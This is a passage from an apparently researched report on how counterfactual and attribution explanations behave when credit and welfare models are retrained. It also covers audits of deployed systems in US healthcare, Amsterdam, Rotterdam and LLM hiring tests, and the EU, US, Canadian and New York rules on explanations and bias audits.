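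Attributions can also stay nearly the same while the population changes. *CredWise* (2026) compared SHAP rankings for credit data from 2017 and 2018 and found a correlation of 0.9959, with the same five features at the top. Yet borrowers' use of their available revolving credit had shifted since the training period, with a population stability index of 0.33 by 2018. Banks commonly treat values above 0.25 as a large shift. The comparison covers only two neighbouring years.

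### Advice that expires

Suppose a lender tells 200 refused applicants what to change, then retrains its model. The new model approves 130 of the 200 recommended profiles, so the advice has a validity of 65%. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) calls this measure validity after retraining.

The lender may not notice the problem, because overall accuracy can stay the same. Suppose the old model was right about 8,000 of 10,000 test cases, and the new model decides 400 of them differently. If it corrects 200 errors and makes 200 new ones, accuracy is still 80%. Only 4% of ordinary decisions have changed, but 35% of the advice has failed. The advice fails more often because the closest counterfactual puts a person just over the approval line, where a slight movement of the line can reverse the decision.

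Experiments show the same contrast. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network, for example by resampling the data, adding new cases or changing the random seed. Each kind of change altered 1% to 5% of the networks' predictions on average. But on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, only 52.1% of counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after the changes.

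Several methods try to make advice last longer:

- RobX makes many small alterations to the recommended profile. If the current model's approval is not secure enough, it moves the profile towards a training case that passes the test.
- BetaRCE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), tries the profile on a sample of alternative models and searches until it can put a lower limit on the probability of survival.
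- RNCE looks for profiles that provably survive every change to the network's weights within a small range.
- APΔS does something similar with random weight changes, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

The table gives the share of counterfactuals that remained valid after the model changed, averaged over all kinds of model change. The size of a counterfactual's change to the input is the average change across all features, with each feature's change divided by that feature's typical variation.

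| Method | HELOC: survived | HELOC: size of change | Breast cancer: survived | Breast cancer: size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 1.157 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 0.689 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 1.860 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% | 1.571 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 1.917 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 | 100.0% | 2.616 |

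The changes BetaRCE recommended to HELOC applicants were about twice as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. If the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method were to save another £2,000, BetaRCE's more durable advice would be to save about £4,200. If everyone followed the advice, the total saved per successful applicant would be fairly similar, at about £3,800 and £4,300 respectively. But almost half of the applicants who saved £2,000 would still not get the loan.

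Durable advice doesn't always require a larger change. On HELOC, APΔS recommended the smallest changes of any method, and 94.7% of its advice survived. On the breast cancer data, only 11% survived retraining with a new seed. One likely reason is that APΔS uses trial updates to set the size of the weight changes it considers, and these weight changes were about six times as large on HELOC. A guarantee covers only the model changes its designers specified, so a lender needs to test advice against the kind of update it makes to its own model.

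*Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) trains the model and the explanation method together, so that the method's advice provably stays valid after small model updates.

Kostrzewa and Zięba took their new training cases from the same dataset, not from later years. A recession could change a lender's model more than any of their updates did. They also didn't check whether people could make the recommended changes.

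### Known failing groups

A developer who has found a group with a high error rate also needs to know whether the rate will stay high after an update. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) found that many such patterns in clinical risk models reappeared in independent splits of the data. This suggests that they weren't due to chance, but it doesn't show how long they last. Retraining alone can change them. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the random seed affected an image classifier's accuracy on minority groups more than the choice of training settings did.

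*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) has the longest follow-up here, covering 11 years and 1.74 million operations on US veterans. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men at the start, and the gap widened in all three original models. The researchers also recalibrated the predicted risks of a second version of each model to keep it up to date. Recalibration returned the gap to near its original size for readmission, limited its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia.

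Whether the gap between men and women grew or shrank also depended on the measure. In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap grew while the gap in how well predicted risks matched actual rates shrank. A record containing only "worse for men" would therefore be hard to compare with a later one.

Even with a fixed measure, it is difficult to show that an update has reduced a gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) compares the old and updated models on the same new cases, which separates the effect of the update from changes in the population. But chance makes small gaps look larger. Suppose the old model detects 50% of true cases in both groups, so there is no real gap. In a sample of 500 such cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the measured gap will still average about 2 points. If the update creates a real gap of 5 points, the measured increase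 will average only about 3 points.

An auditor's choice of statistical method also matters, because a method that gives more definite results can also give more wrong ones. In 2,000 simulated audits, one standard way of calculating 95% intervals led to 78 correct conclusions and three wrong ones, with the rest inconclusive. Another method, applied to the same data, led to 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings that the gap had shrunk.

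### Attribution shifts as an alarm

Lenders can wait years to learn who repays, so they want a warning that doesn't depend on outcomes. Attributions need only the model and its inputs. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that compares the ranking of features in live data with their ranking in the training data, and treats a difference as an early sign of falling accuracy.

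A monitor that tracks attributions can miss serious failures because attributions don't use outcomes. If people with high savings start to default more often but applications look the same, a fixed model produces exactly the same attributions as before, even if its predictions have become much less accurate.

Attribution can also fail to reflect changes in the inputs. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) perturbed the age and race features in the COMPAS reoffending data. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other. The SHAP explanations remained largely stable, and age was not among the top five features before or after the change.

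The opposite error is a false alarm, where the explanation changes but the model's performance barely does. When Zafar and colleagues distorted the inputs from a survey of household spending, only two of a random forest's top ten features kept their rank. Yet its ROC AUC, which measures how well it separates the two outcomes, was 86.55 instead of 87.00. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) explains that an important feature can shift without harming a model that is robust to the shift.

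Zafar and colleagues propose combining SHAP with three other signals and calling for an audit if any of them changes. Their system raised an alarm in all 22 tests, including one where the model's score stayed at 75.70. Every test contained a shift in the data, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms. Combining signals this way reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the researchers warn of alert fatigue.

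A lender that compares attributions across retrained models also has to allow for ordinary variation. Balfaqih and Arief's small neural network averaged an overlap of 0.38, low enough to look alarming, with no change in the population. The lender should first retrain several times on the same data and set the alarm threshold below the usual overlap. Even then, an alarm is a reason to collect outcomes and check the errors, not evidence that the model has failed.

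### When an explanation should change

Some of this instability is desirable. If a new model relies more on savings than the old one, an explanation that stayed the same would be false. Caraker and colleagues accept that an unstable ranking can be faithful to the model it describes. On this view, a lender should let explanations change, but give notice when they do and keep a dated record of each one, with the model version, method, settings and reference data.

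This is convincing for past decisions, since retraining doesn't change why the old model refused someone. Such a record also helps an auditor find out why explanations changed. The auditor can run the old and new models on the same applicants to see the effect of the update, and run one model on applicants from both periods to see the effect of the change in applicants.

The argument is weaker when only the random seed has changed. Even if the new explanation is faithful to the model, nothing about the applicant or the evidence justifies a different reason. In that case, it makes sense for the lender to group correlated features or average several models, provided it discloses this.

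Dated records also do little to help applicants who have already acted on advice. In the example, the lender could use 200 queries to run its stored recommendations through the new model before introducing it, find the 70 that no longer work and write to those applicants. But an applicant who has spent six months saving would still have to meet the new model's requirements. The lender could instead honour its advice for a fixed period, though this would mean making some loans the new model would refuse.

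## What audits of systems in use have found

Audits of systems that already make decisions about people show which methods find faults under ordinary conditions, what access those methods need, and whether anything changes afterwards. They can show this because nobody planted the faults as a test, and outside auditors rarely get everything they ask for.

### Equal risk scores, unequal health

The best-known case concerns a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

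Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

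Their test was a form of calibration, which asks whether patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

E[ Y | R, Black ] = E[ Y | R, White ]

The algorithm roughly passes if the outcome being compared is medical costs in the following year, but fails if it is health. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients had costs of $4,995. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict costs, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had less access to care. Accurate predictions of Black patients' costs therefore understated their health needs.

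A list of the most important features would not have been enough to expose this fault, because the fault was in the target, cost, and an attribution only divides the predicted cost among the inputs. Those inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but the manufacturer had left out race. A serious diagnosis or high past costs would have looked like sensible reasons for a high score. A careful reader might have questioned the role of past costs, but would still have needed health records to learn that costs understated need more for one group. Subgroup failure analysis would also have missed the fault if the auditors had counted errors in predicted cost.

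Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could link the scores to later costs and health. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They also used their data to isolate the cause, by training three models without race as an input that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

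| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

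After the audit, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from a trial and doesn't measure a change in anyone's care, because the manufacturer and researchers only planned to include such improvements in a later version.

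### A readable model in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam tried to prevent bias when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag could harm an applicant. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up one readable curve per feature. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the system, the model used 15 features, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

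The city promised in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, that staff would be able to see which data had led to a flag. It also claimed that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The first version was biased. To test it, experts re-examined older applications that it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in their group. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures from the same counts:

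| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. When these shares differ, a model generally can't perform equally well for both groups on every measure. The shares are uncertain because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

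The city corrected the bias by reweighting its training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants with non-Western nationalities were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 40 of 100 applicants with Western nationalities. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 50/60 and each of the 40 a weight of 50/40, so both sets count as 50. The remaining applicants in each nationality group are also weighted to count as 50. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted training data.

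This worked on the older applications. In 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new ones in a live pilot. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and two other publications, reports that the bias returned in the opposite direction. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

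| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, older applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had not checked for. The model increased the number of investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The pilot had contradicted both of the city's claims in the register. The register entry now marks the model as out of use but still lists the claims as advantages.

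The project's staff wanted about another year for testing. But they could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said such a biased algorithm would have been very hard for him to justify. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased too.

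Comparing wrong flags by group exposed the problem both before and during the pilot. The readable model could show how an applicant's assets affected the score, but finding out whether a flag was wrong required an investigation. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts similarly argues that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred.

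Nobody established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. That could explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. Some of that change may be due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

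The journalists had the model and its code, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

### Rotterdam: the model without the outcomes

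Rotterdam used a more complicated system from 2017 to 2021. It ranked welfare recipients with 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. For its 2023 audit, Lighthouse Reports had the model file and the code. It also had the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the source code of some charts. But it did not have the results of the investigations, so it could not calculate error rates for any group.

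Instead, the journalists first compared scores between actual groups, such as the men and women in the data. Like the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits, this comparison requires no data on outcomes. They then made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. With everything else unchanged, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag people when they were listed as women.

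The two comparisons can give different results. Actual women scored about 0.01 higher than actual men, but changing only sex produced a difference of almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had hidden part of the effect. Actual parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists gave everyone one child, the factor was only 1.09. Much of the over-representation came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

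Rotterdam had a list of feature importance for its welfare model, with age far ahead of everything else. The list could not show how little data the model had on young people, which an auditor needed the training records to discover. People under 27 made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people.

Rotterdam had already suspended the system in 2021, so the audit did not stop it. The city said it suspended the system because internal assessments had found bias it couldn't remove, but it also confirmed that it had not used the bias-testing script in its own code. It later acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

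Explanations might not have prevented much of the harm. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) tried a counterfactual method on the Rotterdam model and got explanations that changed up to 70 features. They also identified five hazards in the way the city used the model, and judged that even ideal explanations could reduce only two: staff misinterpreting the results, and recipients struggling to make effective complaints. Explanations could not fix unsuitable data, make the city tell people that a model had selected them, or stop it from repeatedly investigating people it had already cleared. These judgements are based on documents, and nobody tested the explanations on Rotterdam's staff or residents.

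### Changing only the name

Economists have long studied hiring by sending employers fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. For each candidate, the model had to answer yes or no to whether they should get a phone interview.

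Only pairs with different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only the White name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Seven of the nine results remained significant after correction for testing 14 models.

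Each pair resembles a counterfactual explanation, since it shows whether changing the input changes the decision. But a counterfactual method searches for the closest change that reverses one decision. For a rejected candidate, that might be another year of experience, even if a different name would also have been enough. In a paired audit, the auditor chooses the change beforehand, applies it to many cases, and counts those where it makes no difference. The result describes the model's general behaviour and doesn't explain any one candidate's rejection.

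Averaging is necessary because single pairs can mislead. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the Black name in 443 pairs, and an auditor who saw only one of those would draw the wrong conclusion about the model. But an average can also hide how many decisions changed, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. An auditor should therefore report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap. Some of these decisions might also have changed between two White names, so the number doesn't measure the effect of race alone.

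Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal since 2023 comes from changes in how developers train models to behave well. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not vary the training. They could run a large audit because they only needed to send prompts, but this limits what the audit shows about employers, whose hiring systems would have their own instructions, filters and human decisions. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The audit can't settle such claims because it tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own prompt.

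Paired changes also can't detect bias involving an attribute the model doesn't receive. The hospital algorithm had no input for race and Smart Check had none for nationality, so changing either attribute alone would have left every score the same. An auditor who ran only this test would have cleared both systems. Comparing actual groups revealed the bias in both, but couldn't by itself show the cause.

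### Where feature lists have helped

Attribution has helped researchers find faults in a model before it was used. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a model that predicts who will develop high blood pressure. SHAP gave high values to some blood pressure drugs, which suggested that the patients taking them already had the condition but lacked a diagnosis code. The researchers consulted clinicians, removed these patients and retrained the model. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922 because the mislabelled patients had been easier to predict, so the test score alone would have favoured the faulty version.

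The closest example from a deployed system is Rotterdam's. The city's Court of Audit reviewed the model's inputs and warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination. The court needed only the names of the inputs to identify this risk, not how much each one contributed. Lighthouse Reports later measured the effect by changing all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together. The same people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.

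Public cases in which attribution first exposed a fault in a deployed system are hard to find, but this is weak evidence against the method, because developers can use attribution before release and have little reason to publicise a fault they have repaired. Outsiders who publish audits also often look for unequal treatment, and comparing groups is a more direct way to find it than attribution.

Published audits are also a selected sample. For its 2023 audit, Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed to share both its model and its code. Amsterdam was unusually open about a system it had worked hard to make fair. Owners with more to hide can refuse, and an audit that finds nothing is less likely to attract attention. These cases can't show how often each method succeeds or how common such faults are.

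What happens after an audit depends largely on who receives the results. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information but do not guarantee accountability, because others still have to understand and use that information. Amsterdam decided what it would measure before its pilot began, and an official with the power to end the project received the results. The researchers who audited the hospital algorithm could take their findings only to its manufacturer, which was willing to work with them.

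## What laws and supervisors require to be explained and recorded

Laws can make audits less dependent on a company's goodwill by giving people a right to an explanation or by requiring companies to keep records that an authority can inspect. The table lists the main rules for lending and hiring as of December 2026. None of these rules requires a specific method such as SHAP, so the last column is a judgement about which methods would fit.

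| Rule | Who must supply what | Who receives it | Applies from | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | Company behind an automated decision: the logic involved | The person concerned | May 2018 | Counterfactual |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | Lender: how it assessed creditworthiness | The consumer | 20 November 2026, through national laws | Counterfactual |
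| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organisation using the system: the system's role and the decision's main elements | The person affected | 2 August 2026, on its wording | Attribution or anchor |
| AI Act, Annex IV (EU) | Provider of the system: technical documentation | Authorities | 2 December 2027 for lending, hiring and welfare | Subgroup analysis |
| Regulation B (US) | Lender: main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Already in force | Attribution |
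| Model-risk guidance (US) | Bank: validation, monitoring, documentation | Its own reviewers and supervisors | 17 April 2026, not binding | Attribution; tests against outcomes |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Bank or insurer: model risk controls | Its own reviewers and supervisor | 1 May 2027 | Attribution; tests against outcomes |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Employer: yearly bias audit | The public | July 2023 | Comparison of selection rates |

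### What a refused customer can ask for in the EU

The GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

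The Vienna court handling the dispute appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let the customer check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

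The CJEU instead held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The ruling allows the Vienna court to find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but does not require this kind of explanation.

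That is close to a definition of a counterfactual explanation. A single counterfactual may still not be enough, because the customer must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, and a counterfactual names only the features it changes. A safer answer would list all the features used and describe several variations, including those that would not change the decision. Even this might not help her contest the refusal, since a counterfactual rarely proves a decision wrong.

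The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender that has retrained its model can't meet it by explaining what the new model would have done. The agency in this case also had to explain why the favourable result it sent the customer differed from the result behind the refusal.

Companies can't avoid these duties just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The formula and other people's scores are poor explanations for a customer, but a court could use them to check whether the short explanation is true.

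The new Consumer Credit Directive adds a right specific to lending. Article 18(8), in the text published by LawPlayer, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, whereas the GDPR right described above mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. The new right therefore still applies when a loan officer signs off on the decision. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, lists its three parts: a clear explanation, a chance to express one's own view, and a review of the assessment and its outcome.

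The explanation must cover the "logic and risks" of the processing. A counterfactual could help explain the logic, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong. If "risks" includes the risk of a mistaken refusal, the lender would also need error rates, preferably for people like the applicant.

Member states had to adopt national laws implementing the CCD II directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* gives the same start date for Germany's new credit law. Spain was late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had given it two months to comply.

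### The AI Act: an explanation now, the documentation later

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those for credit scoring, recruitment and welfare eligibility, but the credit-scoring category excludes tools for detecting financial fraud.

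This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right does. Article 86 therefore matters most when a person makes the decision with a model's help. An attribution or an anchor could supply some of the main elements of the decision, but neither describes the system's role, such as whether a loan officer ever overrules it, so the lender has to document that separately.

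BEUC wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that consumers can complain to an authority. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. These are proposals for future guidelines and go beyond the wording of Article 86. None of the three methods could reveal all such breaches. A subgroup analysis might reveal biased results, but a consumer has no access to the data it requires.

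The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed only part of the Act. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), shows that the general start date remained 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems in lending, hiring and welfare moved to 2 December 2027. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits the postponement to three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its wording it already applies. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

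The postponement clearly does cover the technical documentation that providers must prepare under Annex IV. It has to include:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions
- what the system is designed to optimise for, and the reasons for the main design choices
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- test results, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
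- accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable risks of discrimination

Annex IV's requirement to document what a system optimises for would have been useful in the hospital case, where the fault was choosing cost as the target, because an auditor can question a documented target. Its requirement to report accuracy by group calls for subgroup analysis, but it doesn't say how large the groups must be or how small a gap the tests must be able to detect.

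Few outsiders will routinely check this documentation. According to the official EU text, biometric systems are the only ones listed in Annex III that currently involve an outside assessment body. A provider of credit-scoring software checks its own documentation against the requirements, and authorities can inspect it later. Systems already on the market before the requirements apply can also be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

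The Digital Omnibus also deals with the missing group labels that auditors complained about. Its new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be good enough. But they can't share this data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An external auditor would therefore have to send tests to the company and trust the totals it returns, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. After the data is deleted, auditors can't repeat the group tests.

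### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the rule advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, even if their connection to creditworthiness isn't obvious. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

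Ranked attributions suit this format because a lender can sort the features by how far they lowered the score and report the top four. The commentary describes two similar, acceptable methods for a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average become the reasons.

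Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 60:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 22 | 2 |
| Savings | 15 | 20 | 5 | 24 | 9 |
| Credit history | 25 | 27 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 82 | 22 | 71 | 11 |

For a model that only adds up points, these shortfalls are the Shapley values with the sign reversed, using the comparison group as reference data. SHAP extends the same calculation to models with interactions. The main reason is income when the comparison is with all applicants, but savings when it is with those who barely passed. Both results are accurate, so a lender can influence the notice by choosing the reference group.

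The notice is also a poor guide to recourse. If the applicant raised savings to the average of those who just passed, the total would be 69, still one point short of passing.

LIME's slopes would be a worse basis for the notice. Income had the larger slope in the original loan model, so a lender that ranked reasons by slope would list income first, even though the refused applicant already had a high income. SHAP correctly gives savings as the only reason.

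### Guidance for banks and insurers

The applicant's notice doesn't show whether the model works. US supervisors address that question through guidance on model risk, the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is faulty or misused. On 17 April 2026, three bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

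The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model and have enough influence to get it changed. These experts look at the model's design, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor it in use. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as an option when reviewers can't easily assess a model's theory. Attribution could help here, for example by showing that a credit model relies heavily on a feature its developers considered unimportant. Comparing predictions with outcomes is closer to subgroup analysis, and a bank could make that comparison for each group of borrowers.

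The guidance is not compulsory. The regulators state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, so it may cover only part of a system. In Pratama and Tseng's credit example, it would cover the model that estimated the risk of default but not the language model that turned the first model's attributions into text, even though the language model produced the false statements. Regulation B would still require accurate reasons if a lender sent such a text to an applicant. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that the excluded tools remain subject to banks' general risk management. The regulators plan to ask for public input on how banks use these tools.

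Canada's Guideline E-23 has a broader scope. From 1 May 2027, OSFI will apply it to both banks and insurers, so an insurer's pricing model will fall under the same guideline as a bank's credit model. The guideline covers AI and machine-learning methods as well as traditional models. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models and match their controls to each model's risk.

### New York's test of a group requirement

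New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require companies to publish results by group. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers' main duties are to commission a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tool, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

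The city's rules require this ratio for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Combinations can reveal what the separate categories hide. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups:

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 selected | 30 selected | 80 of 200 |
| Women | 30 selected | 50 selected | 80 of 200 |
| Both | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

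Men and women have the same selection rate, as do Black and White candidates, so every impact ratio for a single category is 1. But the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, for both Black men and White women.

Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure can miss a serious disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women.

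The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement, although it may face discrimination claims. The requirement relies on applicants, journalists and authorities to notice bad results, which they can do only if employers publish them.

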